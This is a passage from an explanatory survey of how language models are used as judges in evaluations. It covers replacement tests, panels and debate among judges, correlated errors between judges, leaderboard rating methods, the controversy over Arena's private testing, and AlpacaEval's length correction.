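Nagl and colleagues applied the test to BenGER and report that two judges from different providers could replace a single reviewer on human-written solutions. At most 30 of the 45 solutions were human-written, even counting those written with AI help. The benchmark is mainly meant to rank solutions written by models, and this result doesn't cover those.

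The alt-test also needs the same people to rate all the items, which crowdsourcing rarely provides. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement. They repeatedly draw three human ratings per item, swap one for the model's, and measure how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The swap may increase disagreement by at most 10%. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the human alpha was 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and alpha could fall by 0.04, to 0.56. Swapping in GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, and swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65.

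Their study provides the most current estimate of how often replacement is justified. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, with each model judging only the media it can handle. With a step-by-step prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When each model could use its best prompt, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

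Safety is still difficult to judge. On a smaller set of DICES conversations, agreement among the human raters (alpha) was 0.20, and replacing one human verdict with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.14. On a persuasion dataset, alpha fell from 0.31 to 0.06, and no model passed.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one nearly random rater with another does no harm. A judge could therefore pass the test even if its verdicts were useless.

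### When more than one verdict is defensible

Both replacement tests favor a judge that agrees with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible judge under their measure always predicts the majority vote. In Omar and colleagues' simulations with a large and a small group of raters, a judge that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated. They suggest running the test separately within each group if the judge is meant to represent both, which requires enough ratings from each.

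A single rater may also find two verdicts acceptable. A reply to the meal-box seller might state the £4 loss but soften it so much that either "pass" or "borderline" fits the rubric. Most evaluators make the rater choose one label, which makes the other look wrong in the record.

This can lead an evaluator to choose the worse judge. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have one correct label, and the other 40 could reasonably pass or fail. When raters have to choose, they pass 70% of those 40. Judge X passes all 40 and makes 12 mistakes on the clear answers. Judge Y fails all 40 and makes 3 mistakes on the clear answers.

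| How raters answer | Judge X agrees | Judge Y agrees |
|---|---|---|
| They must choose one label | 48 + 28 = 76 | 57 + 12 = 69 |
| They mark every acceptable label | 48 + 40 = 88 | 57 + 40 = 97 |

Judge Y makes a quarter as many real mistakes as Judge X. Judge X scores higher under the first method only because it predicts which answer raters will favor when they could choose either.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) provides a framework for this problem, in which validation depends on how the evaluator asks for ratings, how they are combined, and which measure compares them with the judge's. In its experiments, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. That gap will depend on how many items are ambiguous, which an evaluator can only find out by asking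 the raters.

Letting raters mark several labels also has a drawback, because a lazy or cautious rater can mark them all, and then any label a judge gives counts as correct. It doesn't settle how the judge should score the system under test either. The system's pass rates under Judge X and Judge Y would differ by 40 points on the ambiguous answers alone, and either figure could be defended. An evaluator would do better to report that range than to pick one figure.

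### Does agreement show that a judge is valid?

A model judge that can replace a human rater is about as useful as one more rater from the same group. Its agreement with the group doesn't show that the group's verdicts measure honesty, safety or whatever else the evaluation is meant to measure. Bavaresco and colleagues concede that model and human judgments may look aligned simply because similar biases affect both.

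The objection is stronger where people barely agree with each other. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, studied how models give emotional support. They put the correlation between human raters on such conversations at about 0.45 and argue that these ratings are too unstable to validate anything against. They propose three checks that use no human ratings: judges from different model families should agree, the findings should recur with new judges, and the scores should rank older and newer models in a known order.

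But judges with the same bias could pass the first two checks. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, make this point about their own method, which uses agreement between models to shortlist judges for an AI dental hygiene coach. They say that only independent expert grading can show whether the scores are right, and they haven't yet done it. The third check compares the scores with an order based on capability, which is a doubtful standard if Huang, Liu and colleagues' main finding is true that more capable models aren't reliably better at emotional support.

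The best reply to the objection is that evaluators can't compare a judge with the truth, so they have to choose between the judge and more human raters. If the judge is interchangeable with a rater, it is as valid as the human evaluation it replaces, and anyone who rejects the judge on these grounds should reject the human evaluation too. Low agreement is also evidence against a judge, even if high agreement can't fully validate one. Tiwari's judges correlated with people at about 0.3, so they mostly measured something other than what the nine human raters, who agreed closely with each other, meant by quality.

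This reply seems right but incomplete, because it assumes that errors behave the same way after a single model judge replaces people. Different people have different blind spots, so a group will catch some of one another's mistakes, whereas a single judge has the same blind spots on every answer. It may also have to evaluate answers unlike those in the validation set.

One of Omar and colleagues' datasets has known correct labels for its images, so accuracy can be checked directly. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed the paper's test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Agreement with people can therefore be a good guide to accuracy, at least for recognising objects in photographs, where the human raters were right 94% of the time. It is a much weaker guide for answers whose errors people tend to miss.

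Without an answer key, an evaluator can deliberately change the behaviour being judged and check whether the score changes as expected. Huang, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and not to solve the user's problem, and its score for holding back advice rose by 3.46 points on a ten-point scale. They also scored artificial models built to behave in particular ways, and 13 of their 16 predictions about the results were correct. For the meal-box seller, the evaluator could take a reply that states the £4 loss, delete only that sentence, and check that the verdict gets worse. They could then restore the sentence, make the tone more confident, and check that the verdict stays the same.

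## How do several models judge together, and does it help?

An evaluator can use several models as judges, hoping that some will detect problems that others miss. The models can vote as a panel, debate the answers, or rank one another, so that the judgments of higher-ranked models count for more. The studies that introduced these methods all reported closer agreement with people than with a single judge. Later studies have mostly found smaller gains or none, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

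### Panels that vote or average

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) built the PoLL panel from three fairly small models by different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model judged an answer without seeing the other verdicts, and a fixed rule combined the three. The rule was a majority vote when the judges only had to say whether an answer was correct, and an average when they gave scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no majority on that scale.

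The rule for combining judges' scores can change the result. Suppose three judges give System A's flattering note to investors a 4, a 4 and a 1, on a scale where 4 is a pass. The note passes by majority vote, but its average score is 3, which is borderline. In a safety test, the 1 may come from the only judge that detected the problem, and a majority vote discards it.

Verga and colleagues tested the panel on questions with known answers. The judges and human annotators each saw a reference answer and decided whether the system's answer contained it. The table shows each judge's kappa with the annotators on three sets of questions.

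| Questions | GPT-4 | Command R | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 | PoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, and this result made PoLL well known. But Haiku and GPT-3.5 each beat GPT-4 on all three sets too, so most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4 rather than from voting. The panel scored 0.014 higher than its best member on the first set and 0.004 higher on the second, but 0.006 lower on the third.

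GPT-4 may also have done badly because of its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was drawing on background knowledge instead of only comparing the answer with the reference. When they added an instruction not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

Voting seemed to help more in a second test, where the judges compared chat answers and the researchers checked the resulting ranking of models against Chatbot Arena's. The panel's ranking had a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with the Arena's, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. At 2024 prices, the panel's three small models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30.

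### Debate

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known debate method. The evaluator gives every agent the same question and the same two answers, but a different role. The first agent writes its opinion, and the second reads it and responds. After a second turn each, the agents give their verdicts without having to reach a consensus. The evaluator then takes a majority vote or an average, as with a panel. In the original experiments, all the agents in a debate ran on the same model, either GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

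Chan and colleagues tested this on 80 questions for which three people had compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an early open model. As a single judge, ChatGPT matched the majority human verdict on 53.8% of the questions, and debate raised this to 60.0%. For GPT-4, the figure rose from 61.3% to 63.8%. These gains amount to only five and two questions, so they could easily be due to chance.

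A debate also uses more computation than a single verdict, and that alone might explain a gain. Chan and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they gave both ChatGPT agents the same role, accuracy went back to 53.8%, although the number of calls was unchanged. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and fell with five. Extra turns brought no clear improvement, possibly because the agents had to read a longer conversation each time.

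Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, tried a similar method, peer discussion, with two different models. Each model first writes a review of the two answers. The models then see both reviews and alternate in defending or changing their verdicts, for up to four turns. On 140 questions, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 72.9% of the time and Claude 67.1%. After discussion, their verdicts agreed with people's 74.3% of the time when GPT-4 spoke first and 72.9% when Claude did.

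The order mattered because the model that spoke first seldom changed its verdict. When the two reviewers disagreed at the start, GPT-4 never changed its verdict if it had spoken first. Using discussion to reduce one kind of order effect may therefore introduce another. Stronger models also kept their verdicts more often, which helps if the stronger model is right but makes the discussion closer to a single judgment by that model.

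The best result in this experiment came from two copies of GPT-4 that differed only in temperature. Together they agreed with people 77.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% for one of the copies alone. Since the two copies have the same knowledge, this suggests that some of the benefit of discussion comes from giving a model a second look at its own reasoning, not from combining models that know different things.

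### Peer ranking

In the other half of PRD, every model is both a contestant and a reviewer. All the models answer the same questions, and each model then compares every pair of answers in both orders, including pairs with one of its own. The evaluator calculates each contestant's win rate with each reviewer, counting a tie as half a win.

Suppose the models are A, B and C, and each favours itself:

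| Reviewer | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the first round all three reviewers have equal weight, so A's score is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.60)/3 = 0.70. B gets 0.47 and C gets 0.33. The evaluator then turns these scores into weights for the next round:

weight = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

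This gives A a weight of 1, B about 0.36 and C 0. Dividing each weight by their sum makes them 0.73, 0.27 and 0. With the new weights, A's score rises to 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.82, B's becomes 0.48 and C's falls to 0.20. The evaluator repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing, which in this example happens at 0.80 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C.

The method removed the effect of C's self-preference but increased the effect of A's. The other two reviewers both put A's win rate at 0.60, but its final score is 0.80. The lowest-ranked model also gets no weight, however well it judges. Li, Patel and Du assume that models that write better answers are better judges, and they report that ignoring each model's reviews of itself made the results worse.

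In their own test, weighting the reviewers brought GPT-4's win rate against four other models closer to the 0.822 that human raters gave it. The weighted reviewers put the rate at 0.802, all the reviewers with equal weight put it at 0.749, and GPT-4 put its own at 0.856. With equal weights, the weaker reviewers had pulled GPT-4's rate down too far. On individual pairs, weighted peer review matched the human verdict 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone also ranked GPT-3.5 above Vicuna, while people preferred Vicuna. Peer review ranked Vicuna higher with both equal and unequal weights.

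### Counting the calls

The table counts the model calls needed to judge one pair of answers to one question in both orders. It leaves out the calls that produce the answers.

| Method | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 judge × 2 orders | 2 |
| PoLL | 3 judges × 2 orders | 6 |
| ChatEval, default settings | 2 agents × 2 turns × 2 orders | 8 |
| Peer discussion | (2 reviews + 4 turns) × 2 orders | 12 |
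| Peer ranking, 3 models | 3 reviewers × 2 orders | 6 |

Calls in a debate are also longer than the others, because each agent reads everything said so far. Peer ranking needs many calls because every model reviews every pair in both orders. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, two orders and n reviewers, so one question takes n²(n − 1) calls, which is 18 for three models, 100 for five and 900 for ten. Three outside judges could compare the same ten models with 270 calls per question. The later rounds of weighting need no further calls, since they reuse the same reviews.

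### Why more judges should help

The mathematical argument for panels goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority would be right 98% of the time. But if the three judges always err on the same items, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than a single judge at three times the cost.

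A panel can be less accurate than its best member because of weak judges, shared errors or both. Weak judges can have this effect even when the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weak judges sometimes outvote the strong one when it is right.

### Nine judges with about two effective votes

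*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent model judges are of one another. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two statements and says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations.

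Kohli calculated the correlation between errors for every pair of judges, and it averaged 0.391 on MNLI. If two judges were each wrong on 30% of items, both would be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 17% with a correlation of 0.391.

Survey researchers have long had a formula for this kind of overlap, because interviewing nine members of one household tells them less than interviewing nine strangers. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of effective votes is:

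k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine judges on this panel provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation (0.391) would raise this number very slowly, and never above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges provided about 1.96 effective votes on average.

Panels with the same number of effective votes can differ in accuracy. Nine judges who are each right 80% of the time might all copy one judge on 39.1% of items and err independently on the rest. Their errors would also have a correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes, but their majority would be right 91% of the time. How much a panel gains depends on how often more than half its judges are wrong on the same item.

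Kohli therefore simulated a panel without shared errors. The simulation drew each judge's verdict at random, using that judge's actual error rates on items with the same correct label and similar difficulty. The table compares the simulated panel's accuracy with the real panel's. The last row is for RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Of the four, it is the closest to an ordinary alignment evaluation.

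| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. Weak judges can't be the main reason it lost on the other datasets, because the simulated panel had the same weak judges and would have beaten the best member every time.

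Even unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Errors had a correlation of 0.437 between two OpenAI models and 0.435 between two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. The best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

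In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. According to Kohli, the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) add in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the larger and more accurate models in that study had highly correlated errors, even across providers. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore improve each verdict but make the judges less independent.

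Kohli tried several remedies without much success. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting each judge by its accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. A statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers did best on AlphaNLI, where it added 0.8 points, but lost 1.3 points on MNLI.

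### How far Kohli's result reaches

Three of Kohli's four tests are about logical or everyday inference, and none has a judge assess a long answer against a rubric. The judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models could make different errors, though nothing in the study suggests they would be more independent.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, a model that sides with the 45 counts as wrong, and if all nine models do so, that counts as nine shared errors. Kohli partly addresses this by looking at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed. The panel had 2.67 effective votes on those items, more than before but still far below nine.

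Nine effective votes is also a demanding standard, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and applied the same formula. These gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. People's labels are therefore also far from fully independent on this measure, and the models' real disadvantage compared with people is roughly a factor of two.

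Comparing a panel with its best judge has a practical weakness, because an evaluator needs the correct labels to know which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than an evaluator could expect from picking one at random. Verga and colleagues make the same case for PoLL, since no single judge was best everywhere, while the panel was always close to the top. A panel therefore reduces the risk of choosing a poor judge. An evaluator with a few hundred labelled items of the right kind could instead find a good judge and pay for only that one.

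Verga and colleagues compared their panel, PoLL, with GPT-4 and with each panel member separately. Kohli mistakenly says they compared it with the average individual judge, and uses this to explain why the two studies' results differ. The studies conflict less than that explanation implies, because on the question sets PoLL barely beat its best member and in one case did worse. Verga and colleagues also used three judges of fairly similar ability, so weak judges were less likely to outvote a strong one.

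### Consistency without accuracy

Panels look better on the SAGE tests, which measure whether a judge contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares each of two panels with its best member. It also compares each of two small Qwen models with a ChatEval debate between copies of that model. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

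| Judges | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong panel: best member | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel: combined | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Weaker panel: best member | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weaker panel: combined | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B in debate | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B in debate | 26.1% | 51.8% |

Both panels were more consistent than their best member. The largest improvement was on easy questions, where the weaker panel would have to change 15% fewer verdicts than its best member to be free of contradictions. On hard pairs, where an evaluator most needs help, neither panel improved by more than 4% on either measure of consistency.

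Debate made the judges much less consistent in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Qwen3-30B's instability on hard pairs fell from 64.9% to 51.8%. But in the paper's main results, the same model's instability on hard pairs was only 41.3% when it judged alone. If that figure is the fairer baseline, debate made this judge less consistent too. The researchers also tried fewer rounds, a different set of roles and simultaneous speaking, and every version did worse than no debate.

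One possible cause is the advantage of speaking first that Li, Patel and Du observed. If the first agent favours whichever answer is shown first, and the other agents tend to agree with that agent, a debate would amplify position bias, whereas a vote would dilute it. That would fit the results, but both debaters in these tests were small models, and a stronger model might be less swayed by the first speaker.

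A panel can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate, because voting reduces random errors but keeps shared ones. Suppose three judges share the same underlying preferences, which are correct on 70% of pairs, and each judge independently has a 10% chance of giving the opposite verdict on any one reading. When the evaluator swaps the order of the two answers, a single judge's verdict changes on 18% of pairs, while the majority verdict changes on only 5%. Accuracy rises only from 66% to about 69%. Adding more such judges could not raise it above 70%, because they all prefer the wrong answer on the other 30% of pairs.

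In the meal-box seller example, random errors might lead a judge to pass System A's note once and fail it the next time. A shared error would be a tendency to rate polite, upbeat writing too highly. Three judges with that tendency would pass the note more reliably than one.

### Juries with rubrics

Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer judges on tasks closer to everyday evaluation, with 5,003 judgments on written criteria. The material included chatbot replies about health, learners' essays and chemistry answers, all with human labels. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were inexpensive language models from 2026. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were what their makers call decision models. These return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

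The three language models mostly shared the decision models' confident errors, even though the decision models work so differently. The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria and checked the language models' verdicts on the same items. In 96.0% of the 252 verdicts, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

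When Rao and Callison-Burch combined the judges into juries and took the median verdict, no jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. This was still true when they gave the language models the whole rubric at once, let them reason for longer, or replaced them with larger models from the same companies. Many of the samples were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the best member was again known only after the test. Even so, the result makes it harder to dismiss Kohli's findings as a product of older models or unusual tasks.

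The learners' essays show how judges can share an error. Human raters gave 36.3% of their marks at the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each gave at most 4.2% there. If every judge marks harshly, the median is harsh too. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the judges lacked information, and a fuller rubric might improve their accuracy more than adding another judge would.

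On these essays, the Decider in one of its modes exactly matched the human mark 51.0% of the time, about as often as one human rater matched the others. The three language models did so between 14% and 30% of the time. A median vote among all four would mostly follow the three language models, which marked harshly, and lose the Decider's greater accuracy. An evaluator therefore needs to look at each judge's results separately before combining them, since the dissenting judge may be the accurate one.

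### Changing the evidence instead of adding judges

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied cases where every judge on a panel accepts the same false claim. They changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models whether to accept each altered statement as factual. The models received only the claim, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

The judges' failures to spot a false claim had a correlation of 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. Zhou and Lin also compared how often all three judges accepted a false claim with how often they would have if their errors were independent. For example, if each judge accepts 20% of false claims, three independent judges would all accept the same claim 0.8% of the time. The actual rate was about three times the rate expected from independent judges for numbers and eighteen times for names.

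Many evaluators save money by checking only the items on which their judges disagree, but this misses items on which all the judges make the same mistake. For panels whose judges share many errors, Zhou and Lin propose checking the claims that the panel accepts.

They then gave the same three judges a trusted reference text for each claim, and the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claims. The judges had the same training and presumably the same gaps in their knowledge, but they could now use the text instead of relying on memory. This was a best case, since the references were known to be reliable and relevant. When a search program found the references instead, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than it did without references, but it also rejected more true ones.

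## How does the choice of judge change which model ranks first?

Most people see judges' verdicts only as a ranking of models. Almost any competent judge will put two models in the same order if they are far apart. But the models competing for first place tend to be close, so a judge who decides just a few comparisons differently can change which one ranks first.

### From verdicts to ratings

The simplest rankings use win rates against one fixed opponent, the baseline. In AlpacaEval, the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, which answers the same 805 instructions as the system under test. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested system's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. A system with a 60% win rate ranks above one with 55% on the assumption that it would win a direct comparison, which the judge never makes.

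On Chatbot Arena, models meet many different opponents, so a model could build up a high win rate by meeting weak ones. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that i beats j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A beats B 60% of the time, A has 1.5 times B's strength. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A has 2.25 times C's strength and should beat C 69% of the time, even if no judge has compared them directly.

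Leaderboards usually show strengths on the Elo scale, where ten times the strength means 400 more points. A model that wins a share p of its comparisons with another is ahead by:

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| Win rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 65% | 108 |

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the second model and 26 ahead of the tenth. Suppose two models are equally good, but a judge gives one of them five wins in every hundred comparisons that should have gone to the other. The favoured model would then win 55% of the time and lead by 35 points, which is more than the gap between first and tenth. A bias of one win in a hundred would be enough to close the gap between first and second.

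### When preferences run in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model ranks all models in a single order, but voters' combined preferences don't always fit one. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

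How often each pair meets can determine which model ranks first. If every pair meets equally often, the three models get the same rating, and the method wrongly predicts that each pair is evenly matched. If A and B meet three times as often as the other pairs, A collects more wins and ends up about 33 points ahead of C, although C beats A in two comparisons out of three.

Arena reweights votes so that the choice of pairings doesn't bias the ratings, according to its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. In this example, equal weights would restore the three-way tie.

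If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model that ranks first depends on the baseline. B ranks first when the baseline is C, C when it is A, and A when it is B. An evaluator who used only one baseline would not find out that the results are circular or that the other baselines give different winners.

### Chatbot Arena today

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026. Visitors still vote between two anonymous answers, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. By November 2026 its main text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

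Arena gives each rating a confidence interval and uses these intervals to work out the best and worst rank a model could have. On one recent version of the leaderboard, the leading model had 1,526 points, plus or minus 10. Two other models had intervals that reached above 1,516, the bottom of the leader's interval, so the leader could have ranked anywhere from first to third. The model listed third, with 1,511 points, could have ranked anywhere from first to eighth.

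These intervals only account for chance. If Arena's visitors tend to favor long answers, more votes will narrow the intervals but won't remove that bias from the ratings.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adds style to the rating calculation. For each vote, the method records the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The method then estimates each model's strength together with how much each style feature helps an answer win. The resulting rating describes how a model would do against an opponent with the same style.

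Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first place on hard prompts, even though the votes were the same. If some answers were longer because they explained their reasoning, the correction may have removed credit they deserved. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials to solve it.

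Arena now ranks models using reward models as well as visitors' votes. It launched these rankings, called AutoEvals, in July 2026, and the reward models are based on millions of those votes, according to its *Product Changelog*.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They examined about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. They mainly objected that a developer could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the researchers had submitted models to Arena for their employer, Cohere, and Arena, according to its *FAQ*, earns money by selling evaluations to customers that include model developers.

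Every rating depends partly on chance, so the highest of several ratings is usually too high. To show this, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored between them.

Arena replied that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score. With this much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true rating on average.

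Arena's better argument is that the advantage from private testing shrinks, because votes collected after a model's release pull an inflated rating back down. Arena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as more votes arrive. Eleven points is small on a scale of hundreds, but it's more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

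Singh and colleagues' simulation of the benefit of private testing is less convincing, because their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena also objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose the amount of variation arbitrarily.

Private versions of a model usually differ. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Arena says it is good to help a developer find its best version. This seems right if the version that wins on Arena is also better elsewhere, but it may only be better at pleasing Arena's visitors.

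Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different amounts of Arena data. They used GPT-4o as the judge to measure its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell slightly. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on Arena's kind of prompt without becoming more knowledgeable. Arena points out that no people voted in it, so it doesn't show that the same training would raise a model's Arena rating by as much. Access to such data was also uneven. The researchers estimated that models from OpenAI and Google had taken part in enough comparisons for the two companies together to receive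 about 40% of it.

Arena's rankings may also be affected when it stops showing a model to visitors. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that Arena retired early has a rating based mostly on English prompts, while newer models are rated on a different mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

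Arena has since started publishing a list of retired models, and it now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Developers can still test several versions, and Arena still doesn't publish scores for versions that are never released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had criticised Arena's first response for ignoring this point. Votes cast after release can correct a winning score that was high by chance, but the public still can't see how many versions the developer tested.

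### AlpacaEval and length control

AlpacaEval replaces Arena's visitors with a model judge, which makes it fast enough to use during development. Its original win rates depended heavily on the length of the answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

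They therefore estimated what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. For each system, they fitted the judge's verdicts with this formula:

P(system wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψγ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term, θ, is the system's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, d is how much longer the system's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer adds little. The last term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

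After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated every probability. Suppose the first and last terms add up to −0.2 for one instruction, φ is 0.6, and the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The formula gives the system a 56% chance of winning with the length term and 45% without it.

The length correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and also changed the ranking. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel wrote answers almost twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus, and scored 34.9% to Claude's 29.0% on the original measure. With the correction, Claude scored 40.4% and the Mistral model 30.0%.

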